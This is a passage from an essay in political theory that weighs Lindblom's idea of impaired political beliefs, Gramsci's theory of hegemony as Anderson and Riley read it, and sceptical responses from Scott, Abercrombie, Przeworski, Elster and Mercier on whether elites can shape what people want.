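If nobody escapes impairment, Lindblom needs a way to tell an impaired belief from one that people have reached by thinking well. In the interview he inferred impairment partly from agreement, saying that the wide acceptance of elites' messages shows how effective they are. He did not treat agreement as enough by itself; the belief also had to appear to work against many of the people who hold it. His example was Americans' suspicion of equality, which puzzled him because he thought it obvious that many of them would benefit from more equality.

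The argument relies mainly on its second part, which depends on the observer's own judgement of what is good for people, as Polsby had objected. For example, Lindblom counted the lack of demand for central planning among his signs of conformity, but he had spent much of his career arguing that central planners could never know enough to run an economy. Voters who rejected central planning may have been impaired, or they may have reached the same conclusion as Lindblom. Agreement on a complicated question is a good reason to ask whether people have heard the alternatives, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because people also agree when the evidence is strong.

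Lindblom thought impairment was partial. He called himself deeply pessimistic, but he thought things were better in 1850 than in 1750 and better again in 2000. He believed people could reduce impairment because it comes from society, not biology, and his proposals included barring companies from political advocacy.

### The attentive minority

Lindblom also suggested that democracy might need far fewer independent minds than its critics suppose. When he taught elementary economics, some students objected that their parents bought lettuce every week without looking at the price. He replied that a few shoppers did look, and that a swing group of about 5 per cent could generally keep prices down. A similarly small group of politically active citizens might be enough to improve democracy. He added that he was perhaps far too optimistic.

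The 5 per cent figure was illustrative, but the mechanism works under certain conditions. Careful shoppers protect careless ones because the grocer charges everyone the same price and the careful shoppers can go elsewhere. Elections often work in a similar way on secondary issues, because parties offer one programme to the whole electorate and a few per cent of voters can decide a close race. On grand issues, voters may have no alternative. If both parties defend the same distribution of wealth, attentive voters who object to it have nobody to switch to, and neither party loses by ignoring them. The protection also weakens if a party can identify attentive voters and send them a different message, much as a grocer could overcharge careless customers if he could quote each one a separate price.

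The attentive minority must also have escaped enough of the impairment that Lindblom thought universal to notice what others miss. But people who follow politics closely hear more of what elites say than others do. They may be better at catching broken promises without being any better at questioning an assumption that every politician shares.

### Is business united?

The political scientist David Vogel thought that Lindblom and others had overstated the power of business. In *The new political science of corporate power* (1987) he described a rival view, in which business competes with other groups and its power varies with public opinion, the state of the economy and the skill of particular companies. He had already reassessed the record in *The Power of Business in America* (1983). Between 1965 and 1970 the federal government enacted as many consumer protection laws as it had in the previous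 75 years, and business initiated only a handful of them. He dated the low point of business influence to the recession of 1974–75. This timing is awkward for Lindblom's thesis that business holds a privileged position, because politicians should be most anxious to please investors during a recession.

Business then recovered. Companies expanded their Washington offices, and more than a hundred organisations combined to defeat a bill that would have helped construction unions picket entire building sites. Companies did not always agree, even about unions. When large companies voted on labour law reform, General Electric and DuPont were in the minority.

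Lindblom could reply that consumer laws are secondary issues and did not threaten private ownership. That reply only partly works, because corporate autonomy is on his list of grand issues and the new regulation reduced it. A better reply is that he never claimed the circle was permanent. He wrote in 1977 that business had been slowly losing privileges to government for decades, and *The New York Review of Books* understood him to think that deference and indoctrination were failing. Vogel's notes record one response from business. In 1978 William Simon, a former Treasury Secretary, urged companies to stop subsidising universities whose economics, politics and history departments were hostile to capitalism. Simon plainly thought that business could change opinion by changing what it paid for, but he also thought it was losing the argument, which is hard to reconcile with a circle that had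 already closed.

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith studied issues before Congress on which business was united. He identified them from the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose varied membership makes it reluctant to take sides unless its members broadly agree. He compared the outcomes from 1953 to 1996 with public opinion and with the party balance that elections had produced. United business tended to win when the public was on its side and to lose when it was not. Smith argued that this happened because the issues that unite business, such as taxes and pollution rules, also attract the most publicity, so politicians expect voters to be watching.

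This is strong evidence against the idea that a united business community overrides the public. It is much weaker evidence against circularity, which predicts that policy will follow opinion. Smith himself concluded that business gains most when it changes what the public believes, for instance by supporting think tanks. His sample also has the same limitation as Dahl's in New Haven. It includes only issues that reached Congress, so it could not include questions that business had kept off the agenda.

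### Rival cultures and class

Wildavsky objected to impairment on different grounds. His chapter in *An Heretical Heir of the Enlightenment*, a 1993 volume of essays on Lindblom, is titled "Impairments Come from Cultures: The Anti-Gramsci". In his wider work he held that people derive their political preferences from competing ways of life, chiefly hierarchical, individualist and egalitarian ones. Each leads its followers to accept some arguments and dismiss others. On this view, an American who distrusts redistribution does so because she is an individualist, not because she has absorbed a message from business, and her egalitarian neighbour has blind spots too.

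Wildavsky's theory helps explain why opinion was narrower in the United States than in Europe. The privileged position of business cannot explain this alone, because business has that position in every polyarchy. Lindblom's own explanation was that Americans had gone further in adopting the values of the highest class, which is close to a cultural explanation. But he denied that such values arise spontaneously. He argued that churches, schools, parents, the media, business and politicians had all preached respect for wealth and obedience to authority, and that it was no coincidence that these values suited the people at the top. Both men could be partly right. People may sort themselves into rival cultures while one culture has far more money and airtime than the others. In that case, Wildavsky's theory would describe the competing cultures without showing that they compete fairly.

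Manley, who prefers Marxist class analysis, thinks Lindblom does not go far enough. He complains that the 1976 preface blames the American people for their attachment to private ownership, although neither major party had ever offered them a choice between capitalism and socialism. "Where there are addicts, there are pushers," he writes. The charge fits the preface better than *Politics and Markets*, where Lindblom did identify who encouraged that attachment. Manley's stronger complaint is that Dahl and Lindblom called for major structural reforms but expected to get them through small steps and through the same institutions whose defects they had just described. Lindblom also warned against overestimating how much class holds back democracy.

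This reflects a disagreement about where beliefs come from. Lindblom thought that messages shaped much of what people believe, so fairer communication should in time free their thinking. Manley argues that ideology grows out of people's material lives, above all the unequal relation between those who own the means of production and those who work for them, and that ideas have only a limited effect of their own. If he is right, ending all corporate advertising would change little while employees still depended on private owners for their living. The main evidence against him is that workers in Britain, Italy and the United States all lived under capitalism in the 1970s, yet wanted noticeably different things from it.

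## Gramsci: consent built in civil society

Half a century before Lindblom and Manley disagreed about where political beliefs come from, Antonio Gramsci traced them to both messages and material life. As a Marxist, he held that classes arise from the way a society organises production. But after a defeat, he came to think that a class could rule for long only if its ideas took hold well beyond its own members.

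### The revolution that did not spread

Gramsci (1891–1937) was a Sardinian who became a socialist journalist in Turin, home of the Fiat car works. Workers there occupied the factories in 1919 and 1920 and lost. In 1922 the king invited Mussolini to lead a government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, Gramsci became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1924, and the police arrested him in 1926 despite his immunity as a member of parliament. Between 1929 and 1935 he filled about three thousand pages of notebooks. The prison authorities read what he wrote, so he disguised his Marxist vocabulary. He never had the chance to turn the notes into a book.

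Gramsci wanted to know why revolution had succeeded in Russia but failed further west, where Marxists had expected it first. In 1926 he observed that economic crises in the advanced capitalist countries did not automatically become political ones, because the ruling class there had reserves that Russia's had lacked. In the notebooks he called Russian civil society "primordial and gelatinous". In the West, he wrote, the state was only an outer ditch, with the fortresses of civil society behind it. These were the schools, churches, press and associations where people form their view of the world. A slump could therefore discredit a government while leaving many people attached to the order it served.

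### Leadership and the people who carry it

Gramsci called this kind of rule hegemony. Perry Anderson's *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci* (2017, first published in 1977) traces the word to Russian Marxists who urged the workers to lead the struggle against the Tsar. Gramsci's innovation was to use it to explain in detail how capitalists rule over workers. A ruling group, he wrote, dominates its enemies and exercises "intellectual and moral leadership" over its allies. It leads to the extent that other people accept its general plan for society as good for them too.

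A class needs particular people to do this work. Gramsci called them intellectuals and defined them by their function in society, so the term includes managers, engineers, lawyers, teachers and priests. Gramsci (1949) points out in *The Intellectuals* that everyone thinks, but only some people have the job of organising what others do and believe. A new class creates some of these people itself, and Gramsci called them "organic" intellectuals. The factory owner, for example, needs technicians, economists and experts in a new kind of law. "Traditional" intellectuals, such as the clergy, come from an earlier order and regard themselves as independent, and a rising class tries to win them over. Gramsci's example was Benedetto Croce, Italy's most famous philosopher, who felt close to Plato and Aristotle but did not hide his links with Senator Agnelli of Fiat. Gramsci thought Croce's support for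 liberalism had prevented a possible opposition from forming by keeping radical southern intellectuals from joining the peasants.

The peasants had no intellectuals of their own, although many priests and officials came from peasant families. This is a gap in Dahl's picture of dispersed inequalities, because a large group may still have nobody to work out its case and put it to others.

Gramsci traced consent not only to teaching and preaching but also to the prestige a dominant group enjoys because of its position in production. Workers who see owners running the factories every day may come to trust the owners with larger matters, even if no one has told them to.

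### Common sense and divided consciousness

Gramsci called the beliefs that intellectuals work on "common sense". In Italian the phrase means the unexamined mix of religion, folklore and sayings that most people live by, rather than sound practical judgement. It includes beliefs such as that there will always be rich and poor. Acaroglu (2022), in *Antonio Gramsci*, stresses that such beliefs seem natural but have a history. Gramsci thought they encouraged resignation but also contained a "healthy nucleus" of good sense, drawn from practical experience, which a critic could build on.

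Gramsci did not regard workers as especially prone to illusion. In *Hegemony and Democracy in Gramsci's Prison Notebooks*, the sociologist Dylan Riley argues that Gramsci saw the habit of treating human institutions as fixed facts as typical of traditional intellectuals, who had little contact with production and passed the habit on to everyone else. This resembles Lindblom's claim that elites come to believe their own messages.

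Gramsci also noticed that people often profess one outlook and act on another, which he called contradictory consciousness. Imagine a farm labourer who says that strikes are wicked and that the landowner knows best, but who joins his workmates when they strike. Gramsci would say that the labourer had inherited the first view without examining it, and that his conduct expressed a second view he had not yet put into words. This gives a researcher evidence of a conflict within one person, which was missing in Gary. But the labourer may have joined the strike because he feared his workmates, and he may have meant every word he said about the landowner. The contradiction therefore doesn't establish whether his words or his actions reflect his own view. It does suggest that nobody had won him over completely, which matters in the later dispute over whether workers ever accepted a dominant ideology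 at all.

### Concessions and the war of position

Gramsci wrote that a group that leads by consent must take account of the interests of the people it leads and sacrifice some of its own immediate economic interests. The political scientist Adam Przeworski later based a theory of consent on the material gains from such concessions. The Nation's *Perry Anderson's Long Goodbye*, a review of Anderson's work on Gramsci, also treats concession as part of any leadership by consent. In Gramsci's account of Italy before the First World War, northern industrialists offered factory workers better wages and freedom to organise but kept the tariffs that he, like many southerners, blamed for the poverty of the South.

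The leading group can concede only so much, because its hegemony has to rest on its decisive role in the economy. Business can give up some profit but not control of production. This resembles Lindblom's division between secondary and grand issues, but Lindblom treats business defeats on secondary issues simply as losses, while Gramsci thinks they help to secure agreement on everything else. A run of defeats like the one Vogel recorded in the late 1960s is therefore not evidence against hegemony, which makes Gramsci's theory more subtle but also harder to refute.

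Leading groups can also offer posts to their opponents. The Moderates, the conservative party that led Italy's unification, gradually absorbed the most active members of rival groups in the years that followed, including some who had seemed irreconcilable enemies. Gramsci wrote that this left the rival groups without leaders, often for a very long time. A parliament can therefore keep all its parties but lose the people who would have argued for something different.

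The critic Raymond Williams wrote that hegemony "has continually to be renewed, recreated, defended, and modified" because people keep resisting it (quoted in Mastroianni 2002, *Hegemony*). Gramsci drew a strategic conclusion from this, using terms from the First World War. The Bolsheviks had won a "war of manoeuvre", a direct assault on the state. Where civil society is strong, he argued, such an assault is like a bombardment that destroys the enemy's outer line but leaves the trenches behind it intact. Socialists in the West would need a slow "war of position", building support across civil society before taking power.

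Gramsci was less hopeful than many of his later admirers about what challengers could achieve before taking power. Anderson cites a note in which Gramsci wrote that subordinate groups remain subject to the initiative of dominant ones even when they rebel, and that only a "permanent" victory ends their subordination. In another note, Gramsci wrote that the cultural problem moves towards a coherent solution only after the new state exists. If he was right, challengers can weaken a hegemony from below but cannot finish replacing it until they govern.

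### How elections produce consent

Gramsci discussed voting most directly in *Number and Quality in Representative Régimes*, where he replied to conservatives who complained that any idiot's vote counted as much as a statesman's. He argued that they had misunderstood what an election measures. Opinions are worked out and spread by a group, or even a single individual, rather than arising spontaneously in each person's head, and the vote count measures how well these few have persuaded the rest. He added in passing that wealth had systematically falsified the result.

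This resembles Schumpeter's manufactured will, but Gramsci had more respect for the voters. He regarded the vote as a real test of leadership, even though the rich could rig it. He thought that an elite that had overwhelming material advantages and still could not win a majority was either inept or did not represent the nation's interests.

Parties also educate their followers. *Political Parties as «Schools of the State Life»*, an article on Gramsci's theory of parties, describes them as instruments for shaping consensus in society. Gramsci wrote that party members should come to treat the kind of rules the state imposes by law as moral principles. If parties succeed in this, even bitterly opposed parties teach their followers to accept the same framework.

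Anderson takes this much further in the argument that bears most directly on pluralism. He argues that the parliamentary state is itself the main source of consent, and that the media reinforce the consent it has already produced. Many people on the left, he writes, think that workers could vote for socialism but that the mass media have persuaded them not to, which he considers close to the reverse of the truth.

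Anderson reasons that people are unequal in the economy, where some own companies and others have to work for them, while the state treats everyone as an equal citizen with one vote. Every few years, voters elect a parliament that looks like the nation governing itself, and they conclude that they have chosen the existing order, or could change it if they wished. This kind of consent is new. Medieval peasants knew they had lords and accepted them as superiors, whereas modern voters consent through what Anderson calls "disbelief in the existence of any ruling class".

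He does not dismiss the vote as a trick. Civil liberties are real, the labour movement helped to win them, and losing them would be a momentous defeat for workers. He thinks this is why the belief in self-government is so powerful. He also thinks this belief is a more stable basis for consent than rising living standards, because people come to expect more each year and growth eventually falters.

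If Anderson is right, competition may persuade people that whatever survives it has their approval, an effect the pluralists left out. A voter who watches two parties fight over tax rates has some reason to think they would also fight over the ownership of companies if enough people cared. Abolishing the rivals would remove this reassurance along with any protection they gave, and people might then become more suspicious of their rulers.

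The evidence for all this is thin. Anderson argues from the structure of the state, yet he says that only historical comparison can establish how such power works. Tsarist Russia, where parliamentary democracy never took hold, did have a revolution, but it was also poorer than its western neighbours and was losing a war. Italy is an awkward case for him because the Socialists did well in the 1919 elections, yet Mussolini was in office three years later. Elections had not produced enough consent to protect the parliamentary order. A simpler explanation of why voters believe they govern themselves is that to some extent they do, as Ingham's defence of popular control implies.

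### Where force ends and consent begins

Anderson's other main charge is that Gramsci never settled how force and consent are related. He finds three versions in the notebooks:

1. Civil society produces consent, and the state uses force.
2. Hegemony combines force and consent, and both the state and civil society exercise it.
3. The state includes civil society, so there is no boundary between them.

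Anderson rejects all three. He rejects the first because it leaves out the consent that the state produces through schools, courts and above all parliament, and the second because churches and newspapers have no legal right to use force. In his view, both the state and civil society produce consent, but only the state can lawfully use violence.

The third version has the most serious problems. The French philosopher Louis Althusser adopted it and classed churches, trade unions and newspapers as "Ideological State Apparatuses", adding that it did not matter whether they were public or private. Anderson objects that this leaves no way to distinguish a democracy from a fascist state that has taken over the unions and the press. It would also make it pointless to ask whether the loss of rivals matters, because under this theory they would have been parts of a single ruler from the beginning.

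Defenders of Gramsci such as Gianni Francioni and Peter Thomas reply that the versions are consistent, because Gramsci was developing a broad concept of the state that covers both government and civil society. Anderson answers that original thinkers often contradict themselves, and that Gramsci had warned that some of his notes might be the opposite of the truth. Anderson is probably right about the texts, but clearer definitions would not make it easier to separate consent from coercion in practice. Workers who know that the police will break a strike may stay at work out of fear, and over the years they may also come to believe that striking is wrong. It would then be hard to say how much of their obedience was consent.

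Riley disagrees with Anderson on a different point. He thinks Anderson treats hegemony as a theory of capitalist power and neglects that Gramsci also valued it. On Riley's reading, fully developed hegemony is rational leadership, in which most people understand their own interests and see that these are compatible with the leading group's. They can judge this only if they are free to criticise, so hegemony in the full sense requires a liberal and democratic state. Blind faith is at most an early form of it. This differs greatly from the common use of the word to mean hidden manipulation.

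But Riley also insists that Gramsci remained a revolutionary. In his reading, Gramsci thought a class usually wins this kind of following in a decisive break with the past. The Jacobins did so in the French Revolution, when they turned one group's complaints into demands for the whole nation and brought the peasants with them. Italy's Moderates avoided such a break and never won the peasants. A socialist revolution would therefore need a temporary dictatorship to lay the foundations for a freer consent later.

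This is an early version of the hope that having a single authority shape what people want could be an improvement. But a dictatorship that controls the schools and newspapers can produce agreement whether or not its leadership is rational, so people's later approval would prove very little. Riley leaves open whether Gramsci's idea of hegemony is compatible with his idea of revolution. The Italian scholar Valentino Gerratana found a possible safeguard in the notebooks. Gramsci thought that capitalist rule depends on deception, but that subordinate classes learning to govern have an interest in knowing "all the truth, even when it is harsh". Anderson comments that this describes what workers' leadership should be, without asking what it realistically could be. The Soviet Communist Party, which claimed to lead on the workers' behalf, lied to them on an enormous scale.

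### The three critics compared

Lukes, Lindblom and Gramsci all think that people's own wants can sustain an order that works against them, but they disagree about who shapes those wants. Lukes looks for a responsible person, group or institution, and Lindblom blames elites, above all business. Gramsci blames a class that works through deputies, many of whom do not belong to it. This disagreement affects what counts as a rival. Lukes would treat two newspapers with different owners as separate agents. Lindblom would probably see them as members of the same elite, and Gramsci might see them as deputies of one class, even if they competed fiercely for readers.

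Gramsci, Lukes and Lindblom all avoid relying on a conspiracy, but Gramsci leaves more room for intention than the other two, because political leaders know when they are making concessions or recruiting their opponents. A village priest who tells his parishioners to be patient may have no such plan, so proof that he was sincere would not show that he had no influence on what they wanted.

Lukes, Lindblom and Gramsci differ most over what could interrupt the shaping of what citizens want. Lukes looks to moments when power weakens or a way out appears, and Lindblom to a fairer exchange of ideas. Gramsci thought a deep crisis could put the state itself in question, but people would need an organised alternative to make use of it. In Italy the fascists were better prepared to use such a crisis than the left. Gramsci thought a challenger needed its own intellectuals and institutions, and had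 to start from the good sense people already have. In a note on culture, he wrote that leading masses of people to think coherently about the present was more important than a genius's discovery that stayed within a small circle.

In Gramsci's theory, therefore, the parties that usually compete in a democracy do not free anyone's thinking about the property system, because they all defend it. On Anderson's reading, they help to make it acceptable. But the theory implies that the freedom to organise is very important, because a new challenger can grow only in associations that the ruling group does not control. Gramsci had watched Mussolini's government suppress every other party between 1924 and 1926. In a passage that Anderson quotes, Gramsci wrote that modern dictatorships abolish even the parties, trade unions and cultural associations in which the subordinate classes had kept some autonomy.

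## The sceptics: people see through domination, or gain from it

When people put up with an order that seems to harm them, the shaping of their wants is only one possible explanation. In 1991 the sociologist Charles Tilly asked why subordinate groups comply if domination hurts them so consistently. Lukes reproduces his list of the available answers, which in shortened form runs:

1. They are rebelling all the time, but covertly.
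2. They get enough in return to make them acquiesce most of the time.
3. They want other things, such as esteem or an identity, and the pursuit of these ties them to the system that exploits them.
4. Mystification, repression or a lack of alternative ideas keeps them unaware of their true interests.
5. Force and inertia hold them in place.
6. Resistance is costly and most of them lack the means.
7. All of the above.

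Only the fourth answer clearly involves preference shaping, so quiet obedience is not evidence of preference shaping. Lukes thinks the last answer is correct because the others can all be true at once. The dispute is therefore about how much the fourth answer explains, and the sceptics think it explains very little.

### What subordinates say offstage

The political scientist James Scott did fieldwork among Malay rice farmers who resented the official Islamic tithe. Officials collected it unevenly and corruptly, and none of it came back to the village poor. The farmers under-reported their land and handed over rice that was damp or weighted with stones and mud, and they paid about 15 per cent of what they owed. Nobody rioted or demonstrated, and the authorities kept quiet too, because a public quarrel would have exposed how little control they had. The newspapers of the period therefore contain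 almost no sign of the conflict.

In an essay on such tactics, Scott argued that everyday resistance is politics, and even collective action, although nobody declares it openly. His book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) extends the argument to slaves, serfs, untouchables and prisoners. Its epigraph is an Ethiopian proverb: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), a blog essay on the book, explains Scott's distinction between public and hidden transcripts. The public transcript is the open dealings between subordinates and the people who dominate them. The hidden transcript is what subordinates say where the powerful cannot hear. American slaves had hush arbors, secluded spots where they worshipped in secret, and Parisian workers in the early nineteenth century had cafés. Some of this talk also reached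 the public, disguised as songs, jokes, folktales and rumours.

If Scott is right, historians tend to overestimate consent. Most surviving records describe how subordinates behaved in front of the powerful, and slaves who stole their master's grain took care to leave no record of it. Historians know about slaves' private opinions largely from people who had escaped or who spoke after emancipation.

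### Thick and thin false consciousness

Scott distinguishes two versions of false consciousness, the theory he rejects. In the thick version, a dominant ideology leads subordinates to believe in the values that justify their position, as when a serf thinks God was right to put the lord above him. In the thin version, the ideology only leads them to see their position as natural and inevitable, so a serf may hate the lord but assume there will always be lords.

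Against the thick version, Scott argues that subordinates often turned official beliefs to their own uses. European peasants used their Catholicism to defend their property rights, condemn gross inequality and sometimes justify revolt. He also doubts that accepting the official ideology keeps people quiet. People across France mostly asked for feudalism without its abuses in the lists of grievances they drew up before the Revolution. Russian factory committees in 1917 wanted an eight-hour day, a minimum wage and politer managers. Both groups had modest aims that fitted the existing order, yet they supplied much of the force behind the two revolutions.

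Scott finds the thin version more plausible. An untouchable in eighteenth-century rural India knew of no society without castes and had probably never heard of anyone leaving his own. But Scott denies that such a person must have accepted his place. Farmers can't prevent a drought, but they don't conclude that it is fair, and many have performed rituals to change even the weather. People can also imagine their own society turned upside down without knowing of any other, as in a seventeenth-century print of a lord serving dinner to a peasant. English rebels in 1381 asked who had been a gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun. Slaves and peasants also rebelled often, although they nearly always lost. Scott concludes that if they misjudged their situation, their view of it was "more hopeful than the facts warranted".

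This is a strong argument against any theory in which the poor cannot imagine an alternative, but it is weaker evidence of how many of them wanted one in the long years between revolts. Everyday resistance doesn't settle that either. According to *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, an academic assessment of Scott's work, one of his main claims was that principled motives do not matter much. A farmer who puts stones in the tithe rice may think the tithe is robbery, or he may think it is a religious duty and still prefer to pay less, like many people who approve of taxes.

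Scott later softened his division of people into dominant and dominated. In an interview with The Conversation, *When the revolution becomes the State it becomes my enemy again*, he agreed that this division is too simple, since people hide their opinions at every level of a group. A field hand might speak freely about the owner but never say what she thought of her husband or her preacher.

### The exception: hope of rising, or no one to talk to

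Scott allows that people who did not choose their subordination may come to accept it, and even think it legitimate, under either of two strict conditions. One is a good chance that many of them will eventually hold power themselves. Young men who work for their elders expect to become elders, and in traditional China a daughter-in-law who bore a son could look forward to ruling over a daughter-in-law of her own. The other is that every social space where they could talk with relative freedom has been abolished. Scott thought this came close to happening only in a few prisons, psychiatric wards and thought-reform camps, and never in a whole society.

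Scott's main example is the camps in which North Korea and China held prisoners during the Korean War. The captors exhausted the prisoners, isolated them for weeks, interrogated them constantly and told them that their families no longer cared. They also planted informers to prevent solidarity. This produced a small number of confessions, and many prisoners reported a sudden affection for an interrogator who had treated them brutally. Scott attributes this to their having no chance to check their feelings and anger against those of other prisoners. But he calls the captors' hegemony temporary. Some prisoners, when reading out their confessions, used phrases that signalled to their comrades that they didn't mean it, and when the war ended only 21 of several thousand American prisoners refused to go home.

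Scott also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave another person what they believed were electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. When the experimenter left the room, volunteers disobeyed and then lied about it. When one or two companions refused to go on, the great majority of volunteers refused too.

On this evidence, people can keep their own judgement with only a few others around them, who do not have to be powerful. Scott's slaves and serfs had each other, but mostly lacked an elite to speak for them, which the pluralists thought was what protected people's opinions. An authority could therefore have no rivals and still not control opinion, provided that it could not listen in on private talk or chose not to.

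### Lukes's reply to Scott

Lukes accepts most of Scott's evidence but thinks it comes from places likely to favour Scott's conclusion, such as plantations and prisons, which rule by open force. Scott himself remarks that coercion practically inoculates people against willing compliance, because someone who obeys under threat needs no further reason to obey. Lukes doesn't think this is obviously true. If it is, though, we can learn little about democracies from slavery, because force is less visible in a democracy and people may well look for a reason to justify their obedience, which would make Lindblom's voters easier to shape than slaves.

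Lukes also objects to Scott's method. Scott admits that public behaviour alone cannot show how much deference is prudent and how much is sincere, but he makes it a rule to interpret it as tactical. A historian with the opposite rule could find hegemony everywhere in the same records. Scott also considers, and dismisses, the idea that people who feign obedience for long enough come to mean it. Lukes sees no reason why the same person's deference can't be both tactical and sincere. Someone might curse the overseer and still take comfort from a sermon on humility. Lukes asks, "What about all the unwise peasants?" The world's religions have given the powerless, and women above all, many reasons to submit.

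This shows that Scott has not refuted the third dimension of power, but not that the unwise peasants were numerous or that anyone had shaped their beliefs. To show that, Lukes would need to supply the mechanism and the counterfactual that he said in 1974 he needed.

### The dull compulsion of economic relations

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner reached a conclusion close to Scott's in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They attacked the view, which they found in Gramsci and later Marxists, that a ruling ideology makes the working class accept capitalism. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of a related paper by Abercrombie and Turner, states their alternative view that the dominant classes accept the dominant beliefs but the dominated classes do not.

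*The New Questions of Subjectivity*, a review by the sociologist Göran Therborn, summarises the book's account of three periods. In the Middle Ages the Church did not win peasants over to feudalism, but Catholic family morality helped landowners control who inherited their estates. In nineteenth-century Britain, factory owners and their allies developed a new ideology that had little influence on working-class culture. In both periods the means of spreading ideas were too weak to reach the lower classes. After the Second World War the means were much better, but the ruling class no longer had a consistent message. It had accepted a welfare state and trade-union rights, which fitted badly with its older beliefs.

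On this view, what Marx called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations holds society together. People go to work because they need the wages, whatever they think of the owner. The dictionary entry *dominant ideology thesis* adds that such a society can tolerate a great deal of moral and political diversity, because compliance doesn't depend on agreement. This is awkward for the pluralists, since lively public disagreement might be a sign that people's opinions do little to threaten the existing order.

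Therborn agrees that the existing order depends little on the ruled believing that their rulers have a right to rule. But he complains that Abercrombie, Hill and Turner define their target in three different ways and never show that the Marxists they name held the claims they refute. In *Conceptions of Subjectivity*, a reprint of the review, he compares the thesis they attack to a blown-up balloon, but says it deserved to be punctured. His complaint is fair in the case of Gramsci, who did not trace consent to ideology alone. The argument from dull compulsion also leaves the thin version of false consciousness mostly intact, since the need for wages keeps people quiet more easily if they can't see any other way to organise work.

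By their account, the lower classes kept their own beliefs at first because the ruling class could not reach them, and later because it could not agree on what to say. The postwar disagreement within the ruling class is a form of pluralism, though Lindblom would reply that it concerned secondary issues, since the welfare state left private ownership in place. Their history also implies, though they did not pursue the point, that a ruler with modern means of communication and one consistent message would have two advantages that no ruling class in these three periods had together.

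### Consent in return for gains

Workers may also go along with capitalism because they benefit from it materially. Adam Przeworski opens *Material Bases of Consent* (1985) with Marx's expectation that capitalist democracy could not last, because universal suffrage gives political power to the classes that the system keeps in subjection. In much of the West it did last. Przeworski thinks the reasons are material, whereas one reading of Gramsci explains this by culture. He argues that an ideology has to express people's real interests if it is to guide their daily lives, and that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale".

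Przeworski and Wallerstein (1982), in *The Structure of Class Conflict in Democratic Capitalist Societies*, describe a bargain in which, under certain conditions, workers consent to profit and capitalists consent to democratic institutions through which workers can press for material gains. Suppose a union could add £10 million to this year's wages by taking all of a company's profit. If the owners would otherwise invest that profit, adding £2 million a year to wages, the workers will be better off after five years if they leave it alone. They will leave it only if they trust the owners to invest and expect to be strong enough to claim their share later. If they stop expecting either, they will stop consenting, even if their view of whether capitalism is just hasn't changed.

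Przeworski therefore defines consent by what people do. Wage earners consent when they act as if they could improve their material conditions within capitalism. Their consent always has limits, and beyond them he expects there may be a crisis. Lukes agrees that such material gains are a major part of why capitalism, or any other economic system, persists.

The theory can explain long periods of industrial peace without preference shaping, but it doesn't rule shaping out. People judge a bargain by what they think they could get otherwise. A worker who has heard all her life that socialism means bread queues will settle for less under capitalism, and by the theory's definition she consents whether or not what she heard was true. On mass delusions, Lukes recalls Schumpeter's point that even a short-lived delusion can have lasting effects.

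The bargain also requires workers to have some leverage. Capitalists made concessions to people who could strike and vote. A ruler who needed neither their labour nor their votes might still be generous, but the theory gives him no reason to be.

### Can a ruler induce resignation on purpose?

The social theorist Jon Elster agrees that people's wants adjust to their circumstances, but he denies that rulers can deliberately cause this. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to what is possible for them. He uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians. If only the satisfaction of wants counts, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them.

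Elster objected to the suggestion in Lukes's 1974 text that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have. Lukes might mean that resignation among the ruled is useful to their rulers. But that usefulness doesn't explain the resignation unless some mechanism connects the benefit to the cause. Or Lukes might mean that rulers produce resignation intentionally. Elster found this implausible because he thought resignation was one of the states that are "essentially by-products", meaning that trying to produce them prevents them. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, keeps people awake.

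Lukes replies that Elster never shows that resignation is a state of this kind. He adds that power need not be deliberate, and that feedback mechanisms may well encourage subjects to benefit their rulers. But he accepts that nobody should assume rulers caused people's resignation merely because they gained from it.

Lukes has the stronger argument here. Insomniacs can't order themselves to sleep, but a parent can put a child to bed in a dark room and wait. By Elster's own account, the fox changed his mind about the grapes because he couldn't reach them, so anyone who controls whether he can reach them can start that process without persuading him of anything. Elster's argument does suggest that open attempts to make people contented will often fail, because people who notice the attempt have a reason to resist.

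John Stuart Mill, whom Lukes also cites, thought Victorian men had deliberately done what Elster considers implausible. Mill wrote in 1869 that other masters relied on fear, but men wanted women's feelings as well as their obedience, and they "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose". A wife also lived with the man she depended on and probably had fewer chances than a field slave to talk without being overheard, so Scott's exception may partly apply to her. Even so, Mill observed that more and more women were clearly aware of what men were doing.

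The economist Amartya Sen found a case of apparent resignation in a survey from 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Women in Bengal were worse off than men in health and nutrition, yet 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows. For indifferent health alone, it was 45.6 per cent of widowers and none of the widows. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction. Such acceptance is probably part of the explanation, but Scott would ask who was listening, since a widow who depended on her relatives for food may have thought it unwise to complain to a surveyor. Even if the widows meant what they said, the survey cannot show whether anyone's power had lowered their expectations.

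### Mercier on why mass persuasion fails

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the most general version of the sceptical case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that humans would have evolved to stop listening to each other if believing what they heard usually harmed them. People therefore compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. Mercier calls this open vigilance. It makes mass persuasion difficult, because someone addressing millions can't earn each listener's trust or answer their doubts. In his view, propaganda, election campaigns and advertising mostly fail, and work best when they tell people what they were already inclined to believe. Studies of real propaganda and censorship can test this claim.

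Mercier's argument weakens Marcuse's idea of hypnotic repetition more than Lindblom's view that business messages mostly confirmed old beliefs. If people are wary of whatever conflicts with their existing beliefs, their wariness will protect those beliefs, wherever they came from. The obstacles to persuasion that Mercier describes are also practical, and a persuader who could talk to each person separately, answer their particular objections and earn their trust over years would avoid most of them.

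### Which protections depend on rivals

The sceptics make it hard to believe that past elites manufactured the wants of the people they openly exploited. Their case is weaker where rule is mild and people can't test a belief against their own experience, which is where Lindblom thought the shaping of wants had most of its effect.

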